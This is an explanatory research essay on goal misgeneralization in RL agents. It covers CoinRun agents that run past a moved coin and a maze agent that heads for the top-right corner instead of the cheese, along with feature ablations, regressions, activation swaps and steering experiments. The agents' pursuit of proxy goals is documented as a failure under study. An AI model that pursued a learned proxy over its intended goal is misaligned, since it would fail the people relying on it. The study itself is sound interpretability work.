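Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common, and no other kind of failure increased. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies made failures at those enemies about 29 times as common, while the rate of buzzsaw failures did not change. Each edit also serves as a control for the other, because both remove about one channel from the same layer. If losing any channel made the agent clumsy, the second edit should have increased buzzsaw failures too. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on another CoinRun agent, describes a similar effect. Swapping the direction for buzzsaws with the one for boxes made that agent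 jump onto buzzsaws much more often, though the draft gives no figures.

The researchers conclude that their edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. However, when they removed the left-moving-enemy feature, failures at enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, far more than chance would produce. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction. An agent may jump into the path of a left-moving enemy it has failed to detect, and the enemy may turn around before they collide. But the channel might also help the agent detect enemies moving right, and the totals are consistent with both explanations. Checking which way the enemy was moving shortly before each of the 97 collisions would help distinguish them. The totals also wouldn't show whether an edit made the agent slower or more hesitant, as long as it still finished the level.

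### The agent could still see most of the saws

If the edit had blinded the agent to buzzsaws completely, it should have failed about as often as the original agent did when the saws were invisible. Invisible saws raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, and the edit raised them by 12.39. By this measure, the edit achieved

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 percent of full blindness.

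Even this may overstate how many saws the agent overlooked, because a level ends at the first collision. Suppose a level has two saws and a fully blind agent hits each with probability 0.5, and so fails 75 percent of the time. An agent that overlooks half of all saws hits each with probability 0.25 and fails about 44 percent of the time. Its failure rate is 58 percent of the blind agent's, although it overlooks only 50 percent of the saws.

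The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but they could not make the agent more than about 50 percent blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. They concluded that the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Two of the 16 features from their factorization of activations responded to buzzsaws, and one candidate is the feature they labeled as responding to either a buzzsaw or a platform. In play, this feature often responds to platforms with no saw nearby, but it might still carry enough information to prevent some collisions. The researchers did not report testing this.

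The removal method may also be partly responsible. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from neural networks, distinguishes methods that target information a linear calculation can read out from methods that also remove nonlinear information. Projecting out one direction leaves any information about buzzsaws, linear or nonlinear, that the network holds in other directions.

Similar results have appeared in other networks. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited the weights of an image classifier to suppress a feature that responded to towers. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps, some of which are shaped like columns, but hardly changed on churches. According to Flovik, the classifier can also recognize churches by their steeples and stained glass. In language models, other components often seem to compensate when one is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*,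 warn that a removal test can therefore understate a component's importance. The 39 percent figure measures what the agent loses without the channel, and the intact agent may rely on the channel more heavily than that.

The researchers correctly identified which hazard would become more dangerous, but someone who took the buzzsaw feature for the agent's only buzzsaw detector would have expected about two and a half times as many buzzsaw failures as occurred. Parts of the network that the feature search had missed kept the agent safe on most of the levels where it would have died if it could not see buzzsaws. Because a search can miss features in this way, a researcher who found no coin feature in another agent could not safely conclude that the agent ignores coins.

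### Damage and repair

The edits are still the strongest evidence in the CoinRun study that the features are real. If a channel had been labeled wrongly, editing it would have produced the wrong kind of death or none at all. The explanations of the three failed levels had no comparable test. The edits do not show that a network's internals can predict its failures, though, because the researchers tested an altered network on ordinary levels.

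The edits also made the agent worse. The researchers recognized this and listed whether editing could improve a model as an open question. Their explanations of the levels the agent failed did not suggest an edit that would fix it. For example, an agent that loses track of a hidden saw needs memory, which removing a channel cannot provide.

It is easier to repair a network by removing features when the network depends on something it should ignore. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment called SHIFT, in which a person read through the features of a text classifier meant to identify professions and removed those that seemed irrelevant. This raised the classifier's accuracy on the group it had handled worst, while removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) similarly removes directions that encode backgrounds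 and locations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that it depends less on them. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to remove whatever makes an agent run right regardless of the coin. That computation probably lies after layer 2b, in the layers that the researchers could not interpret.

The researchers did not report blinding the agent to coins, and on ordinary levels the result would have been hard to interpret. Blinding the agent to saws can raise its failure rate, because an agent that can't see a saw may run into it and die. But the coin is at the end of the level, so if the hypothetical agent Coin were blind to coins, it would keep running right until it touched the coin, just as the agent Right does. An unchanged failure rate would therefore be compatible with either agent.

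## What happened when the coin was moved

The hypothetical agents Coin and Right behave identically on ordinary levels but differently when the coin is not at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested real agents this way. They trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, always with the coin against the wall at the right end, then tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with agents trained from different random starting points.

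The team also ran the network in which *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. It too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and kept moving right until it reached the end of the level.

Hilton and colleagues had found a channel in this network that responds to coins, and had shown that coins usually raise the network's value estimate. They had not tried to predict what the agent would do if the coin were moved, and nothing in their article suggested that it would run past one. Their interface presented coins as a good sign, so a reader would have had more reason to expect the agent to seek the coin than to simply run right.

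Their other measurements were also reassuring. They trained more agents on different numbers of levels. Those trained on 100,000 levels finished more than 99 percent of levels they had not seen, although these levels also had the coin at the far right. Two researchers judged between 70 and 96 percent of these agents' features interpretable.

### How often the agent gets the coin anyway

Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without hitting the coin. They plot the rates on a graph but don't give the percentages. An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often.

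In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and printed figures. Their agent, trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps, got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 moved-coin levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent, so the agent's score doesn't show that it usually went for the coin. These results differ considerably from the earlier graph. Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the researchers behind that graph confirmed it used a different baseline and called the new scoring reasonable.

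The same team used its company's proprietary method to retrain an agent to pursue the coin, and this agent got it in 71.70 percent of levels. That is only about 16 percentage points more than a program that can't see the coin. The standard agent beat that program by 3.63 points, less than a quarter of this gap. Armstrong and colleagues think its lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. That is plausible, although the comparison with an invisible coin doesn't rule out a weak pull toward the coin as well.

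Watching the agent is more informative than counting the coins it collects. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues saw it jump repeatedly against the right wall with the coin in view behind it. An agent pursuing the coin would have turned around. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained in the usual way typically ignores a coin in the middle of the level. *CoinRun videos*, a page of randomly selected recordings, shows an agent of this kind dodging monsters and obstacles on its way to the end, where it gets no reward and the episode eventually times out.

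Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, used these results to try out a formal definition of intention that can be applied using only behavior. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The CoinRun agent keeps heading for the end of the level even with a coin directly in front of it, so they conclude, without examining the network, that it did not intend to get the coin. This test only loosely matches the definition, because an agent with a coin in front of it is not guaranteed to get it.

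### Two cues that always appeared together

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues come closest to a warning when they guess that some attributions had unexpected signs because certain objects, such as coins and long walls, appear together. In their example, the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with a similar effect.

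On training levels, only the sum matters. PPO corrects the value function when its estimates are wrong, and every split that adds up to 2 gives the same estimate. The split could just as well be 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. The differences appear only when the coin and the wall are apart:

| Points for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
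| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Hilton and colleagues used their example to explain the signs and did not go on to ask what would happen if the coin moved.

If the network only added up points like this, attribution would show how many came from each cue. A researcher who found 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall would have good reason to worry about a moved coin. But the layers after 2b can combine the two cues in other ways. Let c be 1 if the coin channel responds and 0 if it does not, and define w the same way for the wall. One network might compute c + w, a second 2cw, which requires both cues, and a third 2(c + w − cw), for which either cue is enough. When both cues are present, each network adds 2 points, and integrated gradients assigns 1 point to each cue in all three. When only the coin is present, the first network adds 1 point, the second adds 0, and the third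 adds 2.

The attributions are the same because integrated gradients raise all the activations from zero in proportion. When an image contains both the coin and the wall, the calculation never passes through a state with a coin but no wall, so it can't show what the network would do in that state.

The false coin suggests that the coin channel may also depend partly on the wall. This evidence also concerns only the value estimate, and the policy could ignore a coin that raises it. To find out how the network treats a coin without a wall, a researcher has to show it one, and it is then easier to let the agent play the level.

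### Attribution on moved-coin levels

After seeing the agents run past the coin, the team used Hilton and colleagues' tools to repeat the attribution analysis on levels with moved coins. They wanted to check whether the coin still raised the value function's estimate. If it did, the policy was not acting on something that the value function still depended on; otherwise, both had come to depend on something else.

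The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. The team also searched for features again, using images from the moved-coin levels. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly picked out coins. Now coins appeared among the examples for several features, some of which mixed them with buzzsaws or colored ground. No feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive, because the network seemed sensitive to the coin but they couldn't tell how.

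Plotting the value estimate over one whole episode gave a clearer result. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right wall than when the coin was in view. The researchers thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate reacted to the coin at all. One episode is weak evidence, but the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues examined 950 cases and found that the coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate.

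The paper also includes simpler attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the value estimate. The signs were again hard to interpret, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise the estimate, so the researchers considered only the size of the influence. The end wall had a large influence, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, but that the maps alone can't rule out some role for the coin.

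This pattern was the same on training levels and moved-coin levels, so someone could have seen it before moving any coins. It would have been a reason for suspicion, but not much more. An agent pursuing the coin would also treat the wall as a good sign, because the coin was always beside it in training. The researchers also already knew where the agent went when they interpreted these maps.

### Hilton's reply

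Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, replied to the 2021 results in an online comment. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections were about the attribution analysis.

The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the painted speed squares. The test images therefore differed from the training images in two ways: the coin had moved and the squares were missing. The coin feature also responds to the horizontal speed square, so some of the change in that feature could be due to the missing square. Hilton pointed out that his group had released networks trained on both versions, which would let the team separate the two effects.

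The team had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. The factorization favors features with large attributions, so if the coin channel still had some influence, but less than before, it might not be selected and would then seem to have disappeared. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed while calculating attributions on the moved-coin levels.

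Even with fixed features, a drop in attribution could have two causes, because attribution is roughly a channel's activation multiplied by its average effect on the output. Suppose a coin channel has an activation of 2 and an average effect of 0.15 on ordinary levels, for an attribution of 0.30, and that the attribution falls to 0.06 when the coin is moved. The activation may have dropped to 0.4, meaning the early layers hardly detect a coin in the open. Or the activation may still be 2 and the effect may have dropped to 0.03, meaning the network detects the coin but the later layers make little use of it. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

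An agent that detects the coin and runs past it clearly shows goal misgeneralization. If its early layers cannot pick out a coin away from the wall, whether the failure counts under Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether a little further tuning would fix that. Recording the coin channel's activation on both kinds of level would be a simple first step toward telling these cases apart, but the team's published results do not include this measurement.

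Hilton also warned against relying on example images. These images show only a feature's strongest responses, so coins can fill the examples even for a feature that gives them little weight. The coins that appeared in the examples for several features on the moved-coin levels may therefore mean less than they seemed to.

### What the value function credits and what the policy does

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall, as the value function's strong response to the wall suggested. They made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or turn back, but in all 114 trials the agent ran straight through and kept going.

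"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the policy and the value function learned different substitutes for the coin. The value function learned to recognize the end of the level, while the policy learned to move right. The two can differ because the value estimate influences the policy only during training. If the estimate rises as the end wall comes into view, training reinforces moves to the right, and a policy that simply runs right will get high value estimates.

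A researcher who understood the value function correctly could therefore still have made a wrong forecast. For example, a forecast that the agent would go to the end wall would have been right on every level where that wall was solid, but wrong once the character could pass through it.

### The search for the run-right mechanism

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) later provided more evidence about what these agents represent. Trinh and colleagues trained one agent with the coin at the far right and an expert with the coin at random positions. On moved-coin levels, the first agent could ask the expert to choose an action whenever it was uncertain. They hoped an out-of-place coin would make the agent uncertain, for instance by spreading its probabilities more evenly over the actions. But the agent asked for help mostly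 after reaching the right wall, and rarely when it came across the coin.

They next trained an anomaly detector on activations from the agent's last hidden layer in ordinary levels. The detector triggered a request for help when the activations looked unusual. These requests did not correlate with the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level, and requesting help at random moments worked about as well.

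To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers directly on moved-coin levels to decide when to ask for help. A controller that received the game image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One that received only the agent's last hidden layer asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so this was a reasonable strategy for a controller with no information about coins. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

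That goes further than the evidence, because they examined only the last hidden layer, whereas the coin feature in the 2020 network was in the third of five convolutional layers. An agent could detect coins in an early layer and lose the information before the output. A controller may also fail to use information that is present. Training a classifier to predict from the activations whether a coin is in view would be a more direct test.

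If the last hidden layer carried no information about the coin, neither the policy nor the value function could respond to it, and a researcher could predict that the agent would run past the coin. Testing this requires images in which the coin and the end wall are apart. In the training levels they always appear together, so a classifier that seems to detect coins might only be detecting walls.

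Nobody appears to have traced the computation that makes a CoinRun agent run to the right. Researchers have proposed looking for it by replacing activations piece by piece to find which ones produce the behavior, then following its development through copies of the network saved during training. They have used similar methods to explain particular behaviors in much larger language models. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict agents' behavior from how they were trained, without using their internals. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 altered environments.

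## What the maze agent does when the cheese is moved

The maze agent fails less uniformly than the CoinRun agent. When the cheese is moved, the mouse still walks to it in most mazes, but in many others it passes the turn toward the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. Researchers discovered this mixed behavior by running the agent, and they chose to inspect the agent because of it.

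### Fifteen networks

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, repeating the CoinRun result.

They then trained a series of networks with the cheese in a random open square of the top-right n × n block, to weaken the link between the corner and the cheese. Mini and colleagues count 15 of these networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, each trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Networks trained with larger blocks did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but the corner still influenced their behavior until the block was quite large.

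Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner predicts reward imperfectly when n is larger than 1. With n = 5, a mouse that stops at the corner square will usually miss the cheese, so it has to respond to the cheese itself, at least over the last few squares.

Mini and colleagues chose the n = 5 network because it was known to misgeneralize, made choices that people can easily follow, and was large enough to be hard to understand. Ulisse Mini also trained a new network in the same way. It learned to reach the cheese in nearly every training episode, so too little training does not explain the failures.

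### Where the paths part

The mouse starts at the bottom left. Because the mazes have no loops, its paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same until they split at one square, called the decision square. For example, the mouse may walk twelve squares to a junction where going left leads to the cheese and going up leads to the corner. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the mouse's route does not show whether it is pursuing the cheese or the corner.

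In a maze with a decision square, the mouse cannot get the cheese by accident on its way to the corner, unlike a CoinRun agent, which can get the coin by accident.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 block, where it had been during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. It can therefore find and navigate to cheese outside the training block. This makes it a clearer case of goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition than the CoinRun agent, because it is uncertain whether the CoinRun agent can pick out a coin in the open.

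The mouse sometimes ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze that the team studied closely, it settled on the right-hand side, well below the corner. In their first online write-up, Mini and colleagues admit that they had expected to find two goals, one for the cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed such cases as exceptions, which they later called a mistake. The statistics record only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so they group these cases with trips to the corner.

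### Three distances

The team had watched videos of the agent and suspected that distances influenced its choice. For each maze they calculated ten distances, covering five pairs of places, each measured both in steps along the corridors and in a straight line. They added one more number for the position of the cheese on the grid. They then used logistic regression, which turns measurements x₁, x₂, … into a probability:

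z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability of reaching the cheese = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A program fits the coefficients b to 80 percent of the mazes, and the researchers check its predictions on the other 20 percent. The fitting method also penalizes large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful measurements toward zero. A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is longer.

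Always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese is right 71.4 percent of the time. Six of the 11 measurements did better than this on their own. The four distances between the decision square and the corner region did not, so knowing how far the mouse still had to go to the corner was no help by itself. In the end, the team kept three distances, which together gave an accuracy of 82.4 percent:

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
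|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most in whether the mouse reaches the cheese. Mini and colleagues report that the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner in another. When they plotted success against cheese position in 10,000 mazes, the mouse was most reliable when the cheese was in the block used during training. It was less reliable when the cheese was farther away, though the decline was not linear.

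The other two distances are the walking distance and the straight-line distance to the cheese from where the mouse has to choose. A longer walk makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese. A longer straight-line distance apparently does too, even when the walk is the same length.

Using these three distances reduces the share of wrong guesses from 28.6 to 17.6 percent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the program draws the mouse's actions at random and the team ran each maze only once. If the mouse has a 60 percent chance of reaching the cheese, even someone who knows this will guess wrong 40 percent of the time.

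Someone with a map of the maze and a record of earlier runs can predict the outcome in about five mazes out of six without looking inside the network. A forecast based on the network's internals would have to be more accurate than that to add anything on mazes of this kind.

### One maze worked through

The published formula also has an intercept, b₀, of 1.355. It gives absurd results if distances are entered in squares. For cheese 10 squares from the corner and 6 steps from the decision square, or 4 squares in a straight line, z would be about −18, so the mouse would reach the cheese about once in 80 million attempts.

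Mini and colleagues must have scaled the distances, but they do not state how. The usual method is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. A scaled distance of 0 is then average, and 1 is one standard deviation longer than average. If they did this, the formula gives a success rate of roughly 70 percent across a typical range of mazes, which is close to the real figure.

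Suppose the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, and both of its distances from the decision square are half a standard deviation shorter than average. Then

z = 1.355 − 1.405 × 1 − 0.577 × (−0.5) − 0.516 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.50,

which corresponds to a probability of about 62 percent, so the prediction is that the mouse gets the cheese. If the cheese were an average distance from the corner and nothing else changed, the probability would be 87 percent.

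Now suppose a few walls in the original maze are moved so that the cheese stays put but the path to it is half a standard deviation longer than average. Then z drops to about −0.08 and the probability to 48 percent, so the prediction changes. This example shows how the formula works, but Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of the coefficients and put more trust in their signs.

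### Two distances that rise together

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was the most interesting of the three for theory. If an agent only wants reward soon, the number of steps to the cheese should matter to it. With PPO's discount factor of 0.999, cheese 10 steps away gives a discounted reward of 9.90 and cheese 30 steps away gives 9.70, whatever the shape of the route. If straight-line distance also matters, the mouse is responding to how close the cheese looks. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for this effect before the work began.

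Cheese at the end of a long walk is usually also far away in a straight line, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two distances. Their correlation is 0.886, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Mazes like the altered one in the example, where the cheese is close in a straight line but a long walk away, are uncommon. If the two distances were always equal, coefficients of −1 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0 and −1, or −3 and +2. The coin and the wall in CoinRun posed the same problem.

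Statisticians call this multicollinearity and measure it with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one measurement's variation that the others can predict. For two measurements with a correlation of 0.886, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.785), or about 4.65. The uncertainty in each coefficient is then more than twice what it would be if the measurements were unrelated. As a rule of thumb, statisticians often treat values above 4 as a warning.

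The team's first analysis had probably run into this problem. It used four distances, and the coefficient for the distance from the decision square to the corner block was positive. This seemed to mean that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese if it was farther from the corner when it chose. The team had expected the opposite, and the coefficient was negative when they used that distance alone. One reader proposed that the mouse was less likely to complete a longer walk to the corner. Another, Dan Braun, warned that the sign of a coefficient can be misleading when measurements are correlated.

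Peli Grietzer and Turner responded with a fuller analysis. They consulted a statistician, who knew of no simple and rigorous method, so they instead checked which coefficients kept their signs as they added and removed measurements. In a regression on all six useful distances, averaged over 2,000 random splits of the data, the coefficient for the number of steps from the cheese to the corner changed from negative to +1.142. The coefficients for the three distances in the table stayed negative. The later paper prints one of these without its minus sign, which contradicts its own text. Grietzer and Turner concluded that the puzzling effect of the fourth distance was a statistical artifact.

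They also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance. This made the mouse reliably less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. The result is better evidence than the regression because only the walking distance changes. It also rules out the explanation that the mouse chooses the cheese just as often but has more chances to take a wrong turn on a long walk.

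The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was a less reliable predictor. Mazes that isolate it are harder to build, and the few edits Peli and Alex tried gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce prediction accuracy. They therefore downgraded the evidence for its effect to weak, and Turner wished the first write-up had not presented it as a main result.

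Results from the other networks support this caution. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for every network from n = 3 to n = 15, with about 550 mazes each. The coefficients for the cheese's distance from the corner and for the number of steps to the cheese were negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. In the main text, they conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, a stronger claim than the results in their appendix support.

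### Several goals, one goal or a weak network

Turner favors an explanation called shard theory, which guided the project. It holds that training gives an agent several goals, or "shards", and that each is stronger in situations like those where pursuing it earned reward. During training, the mouse almost always had to choose between cheese and corner inside the 5 × 5 block, with the cheese close to both the mouse and the corner. A goal formed under these conditions should weaken as the cheese moves away from either, and the signs of the coefficients match this prediction.

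In a comment on the first write-up, Turner argued that the network cannot have learned a single corner goal that fits its training perfectly, because walking to the corner does not maximize reward when the cheese can be anywhere in the 5 × 5 block. He took this as evidence against the view that training selects whatever goal earns the most reward and that the network's biases only decide between goals that earn equal reward. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds this view, since it implies that training would nearly always select a network that memorized its training data.

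Turner is right that a corner goal alone does not fit the training. But a single conditional rule would fit, such as "go toward the corner, but take any cheese that is close", and the agent's behavior would then look much like the result of two competing goals.

Peli and Alex also considered whether a simple utility function, a fixed score for outcomes that the agent tries to maximize, could explain the behavior. Fixed values for the cheese and the corner, discounted by time, would not produce an effect of straight-line distance, but the evidence for that effect is weak. They also proposed a function that gives the agent some value at every step, more the closer it is to the corner, plus a fixed amount for touching the cheese, without accounting for the fact that the cheese ends the game. A detour near the corner would then sacrifice little value, because the agent would still collect high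 values along the way. Farther away, the same detour would prolong its time on low-value squares. Peli and Alex doubted that this function would match the data in detail, but they did not report testing it.

The statistics record only one outcome per maze, so they can't show whether the mouse's priorities shift as it moves. Testing that requires comparing its choices at several squares of the same maze. The team therefore drew maps with an arrow on every open square showing which way the policy tends to move the mouse. Like the statistics, these maps describe only the agent's behavior, because they are made from the policy's output.

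One reader objected that the network was too weak to show how more capable agents make decisions. He expected DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, to find the cheese much more often after the same training, and would bet at even odds on it succeeding more than 90 percent of the time. Turner said such a result would somewhat surprise him. Neither reported running the experiment. Turner also pointed out that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer learned to get the cheese every time in training, so the larger one had more capacity than the training task required.

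Another reader blamed the simplicity of the training task rather than the size of the network. This seems the better objection, because the training mazes almost never made the mouse choose between the corner and cheese far from it, so PPO had little chance to correct a mouse that would choose the corner.

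## The channels that track the cheese

The behavioral statistics don't show why the mouse walks past cheese far from the corner. The network might fail to detect cheese in places where it never appeared in training, or it might detect the cheese and go elsewhere anyway. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the maze network whose activations follow the cheese as it moves around the maze, so a failure to detect it is unlikely to be the main explanation. Researchers could not settle the same question for the coin in CoinRun.

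### Eleven channels out of 128

The team examined the 128 channels midway through the network, after the eighth convolutional layer. Each channel is a grid of 16 by 16 cells. At this point the network adds the output of two layers to the activations that entered them, a kind of shortcut that the CoinRun researchers removed from their agent. The sums can be negative, unlike the activations in the CoinRun study.

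Convolutional filters pass information only between neighboring cells, so at this depth each cell depends only on the part of the picture around it. Cheese in the top-left corner can't affect cells on the far side of a large maze. A channel can therefore work like a map, with a high number at the cheese and low numbers elsewhere.

The team found the first such channel through the cheese vector, a pattern of activations described below that made the mouse ignore the cheese when they subtracted it. Peli Grietzer went through the channels that this pattern affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese, typically around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, usually around −0.2. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other change in its behavior.

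Grietzer and Alex Turner next looked through all 128 channels, using a tool that updated the display whenever they edited the maze. In eleven channels (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), the pattern moved with the cheese. They chose these cheese-tracking channels by eye, without a numerical threshold, so someone else might have chosen a slightly different set. Having ten other channels that track the cheese would explain why losing channel 55 made so little difference.

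### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel that seems to track the cheese's position may also carry other information, and later layers may not use the channel. The team tested this with activation resampling, which replaces some activations with those from another input.

Suppose maze A has its cheese near the left edge, and maze B, the donor, has different walls. The researchers run the network on maze B and record the 2,816 numbers in the eleven channels. They then run it on maze A up to the same layer, overwrite those channels with the recorded numbers, and leave the other 117 channels unchanged. The remaining layers compute the action probabilities from this mixture.

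If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, a donor with its cheese in the same place should change nothing, while a donor with its cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues tried both kinds of donor in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

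The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects behavior, perhaps about nearby walls. The 40 percent could be this low even if the channels pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, because some swaps should not change the action. If the mouse was already heading for the corner and the donor's cheese was near the corner, the best move stays the same. The other 117 channels may also still carry information about the real cheese.

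In the mazes the team displays, a swap from a donor maze with cheese near the top-right corner sends the mouse to where that cheese was. When the donor's cheese is in the bottom right, the mouse usually goes to the top-right corner instead. The mouse treats real cheese in those places the same way.

An earlier version of the test gave weaker results. It used 30 mazes and measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square. As a control, the researchers also swapped eleven randomly selected channels from the rest of the layer:

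| Channels replaced | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the donor's cheese made a difference of 0.38 percentage points for the cheese-tracking channels and almost none for the others. If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position, a swap that kept the cheese in place should have had hardly any effect on them, but it had more effect than swapping random channels. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would have expected in that case.

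Mini and colleagues suggested that they had probably selected channels that strongly influence the policy in general. When they compared channel 55 with channel 52, which they had picked at random, swaps changed the probabilities by 0.18 to 0.31 percent for channel 55 and by only 0.06 percent for channel 52.

They also thought the average hid important changes. At most squares the mouse doesn't have to choose a route. In a corridor, for example, it keeps walking no matter where the cheese is. Suppose a maze has 80 open squares, and a swap lowers the probability of turning toward the cheese at one junction from 80 to 20 percent. The mouse will usually take a different route, but the average change over the maze is only 60/80, or 0.75 percentage points. One reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it. The later test looked only at the decision square, where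 the cheese should matter most, which probably explains much of why its result was clearer. However, the team reported the comparison with random channels only for the earlier measure.

### Steering the mouse with one number

Turner suspected that moving the high values in channel 55 would move the mouse, but he did not record a prediction. To test this, the team set one of the channel's 256 cells to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese, and then ran the rest of the network. Each cell covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so the edit marked a small region of the maze. The mouse often walked to that region and ignored the real cheese, even though the edit changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The team chose 5.5 by trial and error in a single maze and then used it in others.

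The team also tried setting every value in the channel to −0.2 except for one high value. This steered the mouse about as well and slightly reduced its attraction to the real cheese, so the high value seems to cause most of the effect, and the exact pattern of negative values seems to matter little. Editing channel 88 had a similar effect to editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

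Some places are much harder to steer toward than others. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that edits to about eleven activations would succeed roughly 50 percent of the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent for the bottom-right. The team later measured this more systematically with a score called normalized path probability. For a target t steps away, it is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

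where each p is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action at one step of the direct path. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a target is four steps away and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The mouse walks straight there with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.15, and the fourth root of this gives a score of 0.62. Taking the root prevents long paths from scoring badly just because they are long. A path with a probability of 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 whether it has five steps or fifty.

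The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one cell in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. These scores don't measure how often the mouse reached the target. If it had a 0.647 probability of taking the correct step at each point on a 20-step path, it would complete the path without a pause or wrong turn about once in 6,000 attempts, though it could still arrive after a detour.

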